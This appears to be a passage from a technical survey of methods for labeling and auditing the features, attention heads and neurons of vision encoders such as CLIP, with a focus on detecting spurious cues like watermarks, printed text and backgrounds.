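The simplest cause of a wrong label is a vocabulary that lacks the right word. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from their vocabulary, the labels of two bridge features became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with prominent bridges. When they added more specific phrases, the labels became "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge". Someone who read "prague" in a list of labels would have no reason to think of bridges. A watermark feature might similarly be labeled with the name of a photo agency or of a subject that the agency often photographs.

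A method that can leave a feature unlabeled gives some protection against wrong labels. In the SemanticLens experiments on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues examined neurons that mattered for the class "ox" but matched none of the candidate labels better than the empty prompt. Three of these neurons responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which appear with oxen in the training data. Unlabeled features are therefore a sensible place to look for artifacts. The CLIP dictionary also had many weakly matched features, including ones for clip art and video-game graphics, which the ImageNet-21k class names don't cover.

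A larger word list does not help if the labeling model has the same bias as the encoder. Discover-then-Name uses CLIP's own text encoder, and SemanticLens and CLIP-Dissect usually rely on another model trained on captioned web images. Suppose the encoder and the labeling model both treat a garbage-truck logo as strong evidence of a garbage truck. Given pictures with the logo, the labeling model then labels the encoder's logo feature "garbage truck" instead of naming the logo. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that spurious correlations may affect Mobile-CLIP, the model they used for labeling.

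As with SpLiCE, a learned feature's label can leave unclear whether an image shows an object or printed text. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds sparsity into CLIP's training. Its features respond to both text and images, and each takes its label from the words that activate it most. The top images for the "dog" feature include photographs, abstract logos and printed text.

Even a perfect labeling model can't tell which property activates a feature when the feature's top images share several. If every image shows a kitchen and a watermark, either could activate the feature. Distinguishing them requires images that contain one without the other, ideally pairs that differ in a single attribute.

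### Where a feature is active and what activates it

Methods that crop or highlight part of an image assume that the evidence lies where the feature is active. The global features of Ro and colleagues already cast doubt on this assumption. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) tested it on CLIP ViT-L/14, using a Matryoshka SAE trained on the patch tokens of each layer. Its method, CaFE (Causal Feature Explanation), works backward from an activation through the SAE and the encoder to estimate how much each image patch contributed.

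A feature that Han and colleagues call "Despair" was most active on a patch of empty floor, but the attribution highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the image. They report that the feature is active only when spilled pills appear with a frowning face. Cropping the image around the most active patch would have left only the floor to label.

To check the attributions, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and restored the original patches one at a time, measuring how quickly the feature's activation recovered. It recovered much faster when they chose patches by attribution than by activation, in all the layers they tested. The advantage was small for features that were already active in the same place as the evidence. A mostly blank image is unlike anything in CLIP's training data, so the absolute activations may not mean much, but they tested both orderings under the same conditions.

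Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Mismatches were rare before layer 9 and peaked at layer 22, where the researchers judged about 14 of the 100 features to be mismatched. The mismatched features tended to be abstract, such as "knight in armour" or "three". The activation map may be less misleading for the small, local artifacts that often worry auditors.

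### Predicting activations from a label

If a label is good, it should allow someone to predict when the feature will be active. Researchers had already used this idea for language models, where the prediction covers each word of a text. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted it to images by turning small regions into captions. The procedure for each feature is as follows:

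1. A captioning model describes the textures, shapes and colors in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid laid over the image.
2. A language model receives the captions from five of the feature's ten most active images, with the activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a one-sentence label.
3. The language model receives the label and new captions, from the other five top images and five random ones, and predicts the activation in all 160 cells.
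4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

In a dictionary trained on bird photographs, one feature got a label about green vegetation. The captions used for that label included one describing a grassy field, with an activation of 5, and one describing a cloudy blue sky, with an activation of 6. The label scored well (0.76) even though it leaves out the sky, and the feature may respond to outdoor backgrounds more generally.

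When the researchers shuffled the captions, the average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on what the captions describe. They also ran a user study with 16 usable participants and two features, one for branches and one for water. On the 14 images where the feature was active, the language model's scores and the participants' scores correlated at 0.62, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87 because there were so few images. The language model outscored the average participant on both features, by 0.66 to 0.51 for branches and 0.88 to 0.63 for water. These were two of the most active features in the dictionary, so the study provides little evidence about obscure ones.

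Chiaburu and colleagues then scored 27 combinations of three encoders, three image collections and three kinds of SAE, labeling up to 200 features in each. The encoders were SigLIP (an image-text model similar to CLIP), DINOv2 and a standard vision transformer. The SAEs reproduced between 89% and 99% of the variation in the embeddings, but the average label scores were only 0.02 to 0.43.

They compared this label score with six measures that require no labels. Four of these are needed here:

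- density, the share of dictionary features that are active at a time
- distance from data, which is how far the dictionary's directions lie from any real patch embedding
- coherence, the highest similarity between two directions in the dictionary
- the monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a feature resemble one another

Calculated from the averages that Chiaburu and colleagues list for the 27 combinations, the correlations are roughly:

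| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Density and distance from data | 0.8 |
| Density and coherence | −0.9 |
| Distance from data and coherence | −0.9 |
| Label score and monosemanticity score | −0.3 |
| Label score and reconstruction quality | 0.2 |

Chiaburu and colleagues counted a correlation as high if it exceeded 0.6 in either direction, and only the first three pairs in the table did. Two of those three went against expectation. Sparser dictionaries contained more similar directions, although in theory a good dictionary is sparse and has nearly perpendicular directions. The label score and the monosemanticity score did not agree, although both are meant to measure interpretability. They also gave conflicting results on whether the SAE had helped. On DINOv2's final layer, the label score was higher for SAE features than for the encoder's raw units (0.35 against 0.28), while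 the monosemanticity score was slightly higher for the raw units.

These figures compare whole dictionaries, so they don't show how often two measures would disagree about an individual feature. The strong correlations mostly reflect differences between the three kinds of SAE, because density barely varied within each kind. Some of the SAEs were also unusually dense, which makes low label scores less surprising. About half of the features were active at a time in the L1 versions, and a fifth (roughly 2,500 of 12,288) in the TopK versions. In the CLIP dictionary of Dreyer and colleagues, 64 of 30,000 were active at a time.

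A label can also score low because the captions omit the relevant detail, or because the evidence lies outside the cell being captioned. Even a correct label for the "Despair" feature would probably score badly, because the captions for the active floor patches wouldn't mention pills or a face.

### Generating images from a label

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) describes another test, in which an image generator produces pictures of whatever the label names, and a neuron's activations on them are compared with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. The comparison uses two scores. AUC (area under the curve) is the share of all pairs of one generated and one control image in which the generated image activates the neuron more, so 0.5 is chance. MAD (mean activation difference) is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation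 of the control activations.

Kopf and colleagues first tried the method on output neurons, whose correct labels are the class names. In four networks, the true names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names had between 0.44 and 0.49. They then tested labels for neurons in the second-to-last layer of six networks. MILAN, an early captioning method, scored between 0.44 and 0.65, not much better than chance. CLIP-Dissect scored between 0.78 and 0.95, and INVERT, which picks the best-fitting concept from an annotated dataset, scored between 0.73 and 0.96. The test favored INVERT, which chooses its labels by AUC, and disadvantaged MILAN, which produces labels that are difficult to draw, such as "white areas" and "nothing".

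*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of test to find labels. The method starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. In each round, a language model proposes a new concept based on the scores so far, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them is the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts. For one neuron, the search began with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the final labels were not in the starting vocabulary.

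The following results are for 100 neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. DnD (Describe-and-Dissect) captions crops of the images that most activate a neuron and has a language model summarize the captions. The last column shows the correlation across a whole dataset between the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate of how well the label fits each image.

| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
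|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.97 | 5.28 | 0.081 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 | 3.56 | 0.033 |
| INVERT | 0.88 | 2.81 | 0.048 |
| DnD | 0.85 | 3.40 | 0.066 |

LINE is best on all three measures, but the ranking of the other methods depends on the measure. For example, DnD has the lowest AUC but the second-highest correlation. The correlations are tiny even for labels with an AUC of 0.97, so a label can name something that reliably activates a neuron and still explain very little of the neuron's behavior across ordinary images.

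Zaigrajew and colleagues blame DnD's low AUC on cropping, which can produce fragments that the captioning model describes only vaguely, as in "various perched creatures". Their explanation fits the CaFE results, although CaFE concerns transformers, which process images differently from ResNets.

The choice of image generator also affects the results. LINE and the test normally used the same generator. When the researchers gave LINE a different one, its AUC fell but stayed above that of the other methods. The correlation measure, which uses no generated images, hardly changed. Medical and satellite images are harder because a general-purpose generator may not be able to draw them. The search can also fail because of its starting vocabulary. LINE did not find "graduation attire" for a feature unrelated to any of the class names it started from.

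To test labels on real photographs, Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove the named object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the neurons with those labels to nearly zero. In other cases the editing model failed to remove the object or left visible traces, and it was unclear whether the problem was the label or the edit. None of these tests of generated or edited images used CLIP's image encoder, so the scores may not apply to SAE features in CLIP.

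### More than one label

All these methods normally give each feature one label, which suits a feature that represents one thing. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives a language model feature several descriptions where necessary. It scores how well the descriptions match the feature's activations and, separately, how much they differ from one another. LINE can do something similar for images because it keeps the score of every concept it has tried, and using several of these concepts as labels improved its results. But a search for the highest activation may follow only one of a neuron's meanings.

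SemanticLens has a check that takes less compute and needs no text. It divides the embeddings of a feature's top images into two clusters, and the polysemanticity score is one minus the cosine similarity between the clusters' average directions. If half the images were kitchens and half were street scenes, the score would be high, and an auditor could look for what connects them, which may be a watermark. If all the images were kitchens with watermarks, the score would be low, and the feature would appear to have one simple meaning.

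### What label scores leave out

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) put 19 evaluation methods into a common framework and tested their metrics. The Missing Labels Test removes some annotations from a correct set of concept annotations, as if the label were too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds incorrect ones, as if it were too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. Many common methods failed at least one test, including AUC, MAD and any evaluation that uses only the most active images.

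A high AUC can mislead when a label is too narrow. Suppose a feature responds to all printed text but is labeled "stop sign". Generated images of stop signs contain text, so they activate the feature strongly and the AUC is close to 1. The test doesn't check what else activates the feature, so it can't reveal that watermarks and captions do too. An auditor who relied on the label would miss the watermarks.

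Chiaburu and colleagues test labels on a mix of the most active images and random ones, a method that also failed the checks. Such a sample contains few images with moderate activations, where an overly narrow or broad label would be easiest to notice. Zaigrajew and colleagues avoid this gap by adding a correlation over the whole dataset to their evaluation, but they use SigLIP to determine which images fit the label. If SigLIP has the same bias as the encoder, a biased label will score well.

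A high average score is also weak evidence that rare features are labeled correctly. Suppose that 90% of the labels in a dictionary of 30,000 features are correct, and that ten of the features respond to watermarks. If watermark features are no harder to label than others, one of the ten will probably have one of the 3,000 wrong labels. More of them are likely to be mislabeled in practice, because vocabularies often lack terms for artifacts, and artifacts tend to appear alongside more familiar subjects. An auditor can use labels that score well to find candidates quickly, but an empty search result doesn't prove that the encoder has no watermark feature.

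Label scores also can't show whether a feature is used, because no classifier takes part in the calculation.

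## Describing CLIP's attention heads and neurons in text

Researchers can also describe CLIP's existing parts without training a dictionary. The last four layers of ViT-L/14 contain only 64 attention heads, so an auditor can read a description of every one.

### Splitting the embedding into contributions

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) write the final class token as a sum of layer outputs. They multiply each term by P, the matrix that maps the class token to the embedding, to get each layer's contribution to the embedding.

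Each attention layer's contribution is itself a sum. Head h in layer l gives every token i a weight α, multiplies the token's vector z by the head's own matrix W, and adds up the results. The contribution of one token through one head is therefore

c(i, l, h) = P (α W z).

Adding these over all tokens gives the contribution of a head, and adding them over all layers and heads gives the contribution of an image patch. To account for the normalization step before P, Gandelsman and colleagues record the scaling it applies to each image, include it in P, and divide the remaining constant equally among the terms. The contributions then add up exactly to the embedding.

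Each contribution lies in the same space as the text embeddings, so its dot product with a text embedding is the amount it adds to that text's score. Suppose "garbage truck" scores 0.02 higher than "fire engine" for some image, and a head that responds to letters contributes 0.03 to this difference. Without that contribution, "fire engine" would score 0.01 higher.

The sum includes only direct contributions. If a head in layer 21 changes the output of a head in layer 23, that change counts as part of the layer 23 head's contribution.

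To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over ImageNet images, which removed information about the particular image. Replacing all the MLP terms of ViT-L/14 lowered zero-shot ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the terms from all but the last four attention layers also made little difference, so the researchers concentrated on the 64 heads in those four layers.

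The patch contributions can be drawn as a heat map for any text. In one photograph, the patches that moved a location head toward "Photo taken in Paris, France" were those showing the Eiffel Tower. Heat maps for class names correctly labeled 75.2% of pixels as object or background, compared with 70.3% for the best older method tested. But as with the activation maps of SAE features, a highlighted patch does not always contain the evidence.

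### Choosing descriptions for a head

The algorithm that describes a head is called TextSpan. It needs the head's contributions for many images and the embeddings of a list of candidate descriptions. Gandelsman and colleagues used 3,498 descriptions written by ChatGPT, including extra ones for patterns they had noticed, such as colors and letters. TextSpan then works as follows:

1. For each candidate, compute the dot product with the head's contribution to every image, and measure how much it varies between images.
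2. Keep the candidate with the highest variance.
3. Remove that candidate's direction from the head's contributions and from the other candidates.
4. Return to step 1 until there are enough descriptions.

Step 3 keeps the list from filling with near-synonyms. Suppose a head's output has a variance of 4 along the direction for "red" and 1 along a perpendicular direction for "triangle". The candidate "orange" has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with "red", and the rest of it points in a direction where the head's output has no variance. The variance along "orange" is 0.81 × 4, or 3.24, so without step 3 it would come second. Once TextSpan has removed the "red" direction, "orange" has no variance left and "triangle" comes second.

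Gandelsman and colleagues used 60 descriptions per head and replaced each head's output with the part that its descriptions span. Accuracy was 72.77% even when they also replaced all the other terms with their averages, so the descriptions together cover most of what zero-shot classification needs. For some heads, the first few descriptions concern a single property. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so layer 23 is the last.

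| Head | Property | Two of its top descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
| Layer 22, head 11 | Color | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Location | "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people" |
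| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |

Other heads have no clear role. Gandelsman and colleagues did not count them. They suggest that some may have no coherent property, that the candidate list may lack the right description, or that some heads may make sense only together.

*Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) counts how many of each head's top five descriptions fit a single label. ChatGPT read the five descriptions and proposed the label. Three other language models then judged whether each description fitted it, and a description counted only if all three agreed that it did, so each head has a score from 0 to 5. The table shows the number of heads with each score in two versions of ViT-L/14. One was trained on OpenAI's data, and the other, which Gandelsman and colleagues studied, was trained on the public LAION-2B collection.

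| Training data | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 3 | 7 | 14 | 19 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 16 |

By this count, about a third of the heads in the LAION-2B version have a fully consistent role, and only three have almost none. But vague labels score too high. Head 9 of layer 23 has a full score with the label "Descriptive", although its descriptions in the original list include an ornate cathedral, a seagull and a clover. Three more of the 21 heads with full scores have equally vague labels, such as "Visual".

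### Removing the location heads

Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether these roles could reduce CLIP's reliance on backgrounds in Waterbirds. They read the descriptions, assigned a role to each head by hand, and replaced the direct contributions of all the heads for geographic location or type of place with their averages. The results for zero-shot classification with ViT-L/14 were:

| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
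|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

The ablation corrected at least a quarter of the predictions for landbirds on water, which is good evidence that CLIP uses what these heads contribute. As a control, the researchers removed ten random heads in each of five trials. The best trial raised worst-group accuracy to 57.7%, which is well short of 72.9% but ten points above the starting value, so a gain after removing heads is weak evidence without such a control.

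The benefit was smaller in other versions of CLIP. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% to 57.5% for ViT-B/16, where the best random trial reached 52.3%, and from 37.2% to 43.3% for ViT-H/14. In both models, accuracy on waterbirds on water fell by several points, presumably because the background had been helping to classify them.

The researchers knew in advance that the background was the problem. An auditor without that knowledge could read all 64 lists of descriptions but would have no reason to choose the location heads over the color or texture heads.

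### Encoders without a text encoder

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extends the method to DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT. Some of these have more complicated architectures than CLIP, so its program works backward from the final vector, splitting it at every linear step and stopping at nonlinear ones.

These encoders have no matching text encoder, so the contributions have to be translated into CLIP's space. Each part gets its own linear map, and training adjusts the maps so that the translated contributions sum to a vector that points in the same direction as CLIP's image embedding. A penalty keeps each map close to a rotation, so a part that varies more with shape than with texture should still do so after translation.

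The translation is rough. For DeiT, the researchers could check it against descriptions based on the network's own ImageNet classifier. Only 18.5% of the top ten descriptions matched exactly, compared with 8% when they used one map for all parts.

Balasubramanian and colleagues found that several model components often encode the same property, and that a single component often encodes several properties. They therefore score every component on each property instead of assigning it a single role. The user describes a property with a few examples, such as "sea", "forest" and "city" for location. The score is the correlation between the component's output and the whole embedding, both restricted to the directions of those examples.

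On a cleaned-up version of Waterbirds, removing the ten parts most specific to location raised worst-group accuracy from 50.7% to 74.4% for CLIP, from 80.0% to 91.1% for DINO, and from 96.7% to 97.8% for DINOv2, which had little room to improve. With the scores, nobody has to label heads by hand, but the user still has to name the spurious feature.

### Heads and social bias

Madasu and colleagues used their consistency scores to test whether the heads with clear roles also contribute to social bias. They first set the attention weights of all heads with a score of 5 to zero. For the LAION-2B version of ViT-L/14, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 80.1% on CIFAR-100, a general image test, and from 26.4% to 16.4% on a test of recognizing countries. Removing the low-scoring heads lowered accuracy less, but there were only three of them. As a fairer control, they removed the same number of random heads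 as high-scoring ones, which also lowered accuracy less.

Madasu and colleagues measured bias by ranking photographs of faces by similarity to neutral prompts for 104 occupations and calculating MaxSkew, which is higher when the top-ranked images over-represent one group. Without the high-scoring heads, skew by race fell from 61.9 to 55.6 and skew by gender from 43.0 to 39.2. They see a paradox in this, since the heads that matter most for accuracy also amplify bias.

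The evidence for the second half of the paradox is weaker. Most of the six models changed less, and in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, skew by race rose slightly, from 59.3 to 59.8. The bias results also have no control in which random heads were removed. A damaged encoder may rank faces more randomly, which could reduce skew even if the removed heads had nothing to do with race or gender. The largest fall in racial skew, from 64.6 to 55.6, was in a ViT-B/16 model that also lost 16.5 points on CIFAR-100.

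In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads linked to demographic bias. They used the LAION-2B version of ViT-L/14 to classify 25,416 photographs of people into 42 professions. For each head and profession, they averaged the head's contributions and compared the average with text embeddings for the profession and for groups such as "woman" or "older person". Heads whose average aligned clearly with one group became candidates, and four passed the thresholds for gender.

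Averaging these four heads lowered the overall association between gender and predicted profession from 0.381 to 0.362, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging random heads from the same layers left it at 0.381. However, the researchers chose the thresholds by searching 2,400 combinations for the one that most reduced bias on the same images without lowering accuracy. The random heads were not selected this way, so the comparison probably overstates how much the four heads differ from others. Accuracy also rose from 64.3% to 64.7%, but this is weak evidence that a bias was corrected. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) found that removing a single well-chosen head from a smaller CLIP model could improve image-text retrieval by up to 1.2%.

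The effect on doctors was much larger. CLIP misclassified 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of the male doctors.

| Heads averaged | Female doctors classified as nurses | Female doctors classified as doctors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 13.4% |
| Layer 21, head 2 | 74.3% | 14.0% |
| Layer 23, head 4 | 60.9% | 26.3% |
| All four | 55.3% | 29.6% |

Averaging all four heads led CLIP to classify about 41 fewer of the 179 women as nurses. Most of the effect came from head 4 of layer 23, which Madasu and colleagues had labeled "People". Head 2 of layer 21 had much less effect, although its first two descriptions in the original TextSpan list refer to photos of a woman and of a man. A description can therefore show that a head encodes gender without indicating how much the predictions depend on that head.

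Accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points, because part of CLIP's success with nurses had come from the same association. The method also failed for age. Removing three candidate heads barely changed the overall association (0.224 to 0.222), and the largest disparity, between young and older guards, did not shrink. Head 4 of layer 23 was a candidate for both gender and age, and removing it slightly increased the age disparity among guards.

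### Heads that read printed text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used attention patterns rather than text descriptions to find the heads that process printed text. They pasted words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention from the class token to the image patches went to the words. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest.

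The researchers then went down the ranking and removed heads one at a time, keeping a removal only if it improved accuracy on images with misleading text. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point. A removed head no longer writes to the class token, so later layers also receive the changed token.

The main test used images from 100 ImageNet classes, with the name of a wrong class pasted at a random place in each image. For comparison, the last column shows the unmodified encoder's accuracy after software finds and blurs the text.

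| Encoder | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy with text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |

ViT-L scored 79.8% without pasted words, so removing the heads recovered nearly three quarters of the loss. Removing them also improved accuracy on photographs with handwritten notes, which the researchers had not used to choose the heads. On one such test, ViT-L's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 71.0%. In a version of CLIP for skin lesions, pasted words had lowered accuracy on one melanoma test from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads brought it back to 81.4%.

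As with the truck logos, encoded information did not always affect the classification. A linear probe on the last layer identified the pasted word in more than 99% of images, yet ViT-L classified about half of them correctly.

The highest-ranked head in ViT-B also responds to watermarks. Its attention to the image was low for most ordinary ImageNet photographs but much higher for a second group of them, many of which contained watermarks, copyright tags or other incidental text. A linear classifier trained to separate images with pasted words from ordinary ones did so perfectly, but it classified many photographs with real text as text-free. The head's attention was less accurate on that task (an AUC of 0.887) but seems to detect naturally occurring text better.

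Removing the heads hurts performance on tasks that depend on text. ViT-L's accuracy at recognizing printed words, given a short list of options, fell from 65.8% to 35.5%. Blurring worked better as a defense in every model in the table, although it has to run on each new image. Removing the heads also protects only the class token, so a system that uses CLIP's patch tokens may still receive the text.

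### From heads to neurons

Heads are easy to list and their direct contributions add up exactly, but each head handles too many features for an auditor to remove a single spurious one. Replacing the output of the head labeled "People" with its average removes everything it contributes about people, and the text heads respond to street signs as well as watermarks. Ablating SAE features can be more selective. An auditor can also look at the neurons in the MLPs.

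A neuron's direct contribution to the embedding is negligible, as the near-constant MLP terms suggest. Much of its effect is on the patch tokens and reaches the embedding only through later attention heads. Switching the neuron off and rerunning the network would capture these indirect effects, but other neurons often encode the same information and compensate for the loss.

In their later work on neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues therefore calculate a second-order effect, which follows a neuron's output through every later attention head and from there directly to the embedding. For a neuron that has activation p on token i and writes the vector w, each later head contributes

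p α (P W w),

where α is the head's attention from the class token to token i, and W is the head's matrix. The second-order effect is the sum over all tokens and later heads. The part in parentheses is the same for every image, apart from the normalization.

Averaging the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 of ViT-B/32 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Averaging the neurons' activations instead, and letting the rest of the network respond, gave an accuracy of 52.3%. The second-order calculation reveals more of what the neurons contribute, but the 52.3% figure is closer to what would happen if they stopped working. A large second-order effect therefore does not prove that predictions would change without the neurons. The calculation also omits any influence a neuron has on the attention patterns of later heads.

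Each neuron had a significant effect on less than 2% of images, and that effect lay close to a single direction in the embedding space. Gandelsman and colleagues could therefore describe the direction as a weighted sum of text embeddings, much as SpLiCE describes an image. With 128 descriptions per neuron, accuracy came close to the original model's.

The examples of mixed neurons mentioned earlier, such as the one for ships and cars, come from these descriptions. To test whether such mixtures could mislead CLIP, the researchers chose pairs of classes and found words that influential neurons associated with the wrong class. A language model combined these words with the name of the right class, an image generator drew the scenes, and CLIP chose between the two classes. It misclassified an average of 22.7 out of 100 dog images as deer, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons.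 For the other four pairs, the average was between 5.3 and 8.0. The associations can therefore cause errors, but CLIP still classified most of these images correctly.

### Pairing neurons with heads

The ResNet versions of CLIP need a different calculation because they apply a ReLU after each addition, so the embedding is not a sum over layers. Only the last step, in which attention heads combine the image patches into one embedding, can be split exactly. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) split this step into contributions from each neuron-head pair. Each head's matrix has one row per neuron in the last convolutional layer, so they can compute a pair's contribution by multiplying the neuron's activation on each patch by the head's attention to that patch and by the neuron's row, then summing over the patches.

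A single direction approximates the contribution of a neuron-head pair better than that of a whole neuron. When Bu and Gandelsman reduced every pair's contribution to a single direction, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 70.7%, while doing the same for whole neurons lowered it to 66.9%. Pairs can also be more specific than neurons. For example, one neuron responded to butterflies in general, but its pair with one of the heads responded most to clothing with butterflies on it. In principle, pairs could separate a watermark from other properties that activate the same neuron.

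But many pairs still respond to unrelated things, and their descriptions can be obscure. For example, the top word for one pair whose images mostly show people is "cnn". The model also has more than 100,000 pairs. Keeping the most important fifth and averaging the rest lowered accuracy by only about 5%, but that fifth still contains more than 20,000 pairs, about as many items as a typical SAE dictionary.

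## Spurious features found by inspecting dictionaries and neurons

A simple way to find spurious features is to read through a list of labeled features or neurons and pick out the suspicious ones. Researchers have inspected CLIP this way since its release in 2021, and programs now do part of the searching. The evidence is mostly observational, because researchers look at what activates a feature without changing the network.

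### Printed text

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked at the images that most activated individual neurons in CLIP. Early on, they found a neuron that responds both to pictures of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". They examined the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models and could interpret most of the neurons. For some neurons, a team member also labeled more than 1,500 images by hand to see how the mix of images changed with activation strength.

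Some CLIP neurons respond both to a thing and to its written name, which suggests that a written word could mislead the model. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* confirms this with a photograph of a meerkat that has the word "iPod" written over it eight times. CLIP gave the image a 95.5% probability of being an iPod and 0.2% of being a meerkat. This shows that CLIP uses printed text, but not which neurons are responsible. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a companion article, describes a more specific test in which researchers forced a finance neuron to be active, and the model classified a dog as a piggy bank. Artificially activating the neuron can therefore change a prediction, but the test doesn't measure how often the neuron does so on ordinary photographs.

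Liu and colleagues, who trained a dictionary on individual attention heads, replaced some of the looking with two scores. The clarity score of a feature is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate it. Text features tend to score low, because their images share lettering but not a subject. A feature with no coherent meaning would also score low, so a second score tests for text directly. The researchers paste words onto unlabeled images and estimate how much more active the feature would become if the head paid more attention to each patch. They set negative values to zero and average the rest over the patches with text (T) and over the other patches (R). The score is

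T / (T + R).

The score is 0.75, for example, when the averages are 0.03 on the text and 0.01 elsewhere. Liu and colleagues average both scores over all the features in a head and select only the heads with extreme values, leaving the rest unassigned. The method needs no class labels, but the person searching has to know to paste text.

### Watermarks

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, tried to find artifacts without specifying them in advance. They reasoned that in a network trained to recognize objects, a unit that detects watermarks should behave differently from most of the other units in its layer. DORA searches for such outliers as follows:

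1. For each unit, a program starts from random noise and adjusts the image until it activates the unit strongly. It repeats this several times from different starting points.
2. The network processes these synthetic images, and the program records the average activation of every unit in the layer. Unit i now has a vector r_i, with one entry for each unit.
3. The distance between units i and j is √((1 − cos(r_i, r_j)) / 2). It is 0 if their images affect the layer in the same way and about 0.71 if the two vectors are perpendicular.
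4. An outlier detector flags the units that are most isolated from their nearest neighbors. The user decides what share of the layer to flag.

Synthetic images are useful for finding out what a unit detects when the training data is secret. For example, CLIP's ResNet-50 has a unit for Star Wars, but ImageNet contains no Star Wars pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most are a misleading guide to what it detects.

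Bykov and colleagues first tested the search on a case with a known answer. They trained a ResNet-18 on 200 classes of photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits, then checked whether the search singled out the output units for digits. The distance and outlier detector they used in later searches gave an AUC of 0.87. Other detectors scored between 0.61 and 0.87 with the same distance.

They then searched three networks trained on ImageNet, looked at the synthetic images of the flagged units, and found several that resembled Chinese or Latin characters.

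| Network | Units in the layer | Share flagged | Character detectors identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 1% | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 1% | 4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,024 | 1% | 1 |
| DenseNet-121, wider search | 1,024 | 3.5% | 2 |

To confirm what these units detect, the researchers made two copies of a set of photographs and added watermarks of random characters to one copy. The ResNet-18 unit's activation separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.94. Because the characters were random, the unit can't have been responding to particular words. Its nearest neighbors in the layer also responded to the watermarks, including some that the search had not flagged. The Latin-text unit in DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.84, and 0.81 after the researchers retrained the whole network on chest X-rays.

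There is also a hint that the ResNet-18 units affect predictions. The network classified their synthetic images mostly as cartons, swabs, aprons, monitors and brooms, and earlier research had found Chinese watermarks on many ImageNet photographs of cartons. But the synthetic images look very different from photographs, so this is weak evidence about how the units affect predictions in ordinary use.

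In CLIP's ResNet-50, DORA flagged six of 2,048 units, none of them watermark detectors. The strongest outlier responded to white backgrounds, and the other five seemed to detect rare but legitimate things. However, Hufe and colleagues later found an attention head in another CLIP model that responds to watermarks. DORA may have missed watermark units in the ResNet-50. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss an artifact if many units respond to it, because those units are then no longer outliers. Reading text is a normal part of matching images with captions, so a watermark unit would have many similar neighbors.

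### Backgrounds and co-occurring objects

An outlier search is also unlikely to flag a feature for beaches, which are common in photographs. A beach feature is suspicious only when it appears unusually often with one class, so a search for such features needs class labels. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) automated this kind of search using an SAE trained on the tokens of CLIP ViT-L/14. For each class, it separates target features, which are essential for recognizing the class, from context features, and identifies the strongest context features as biases.

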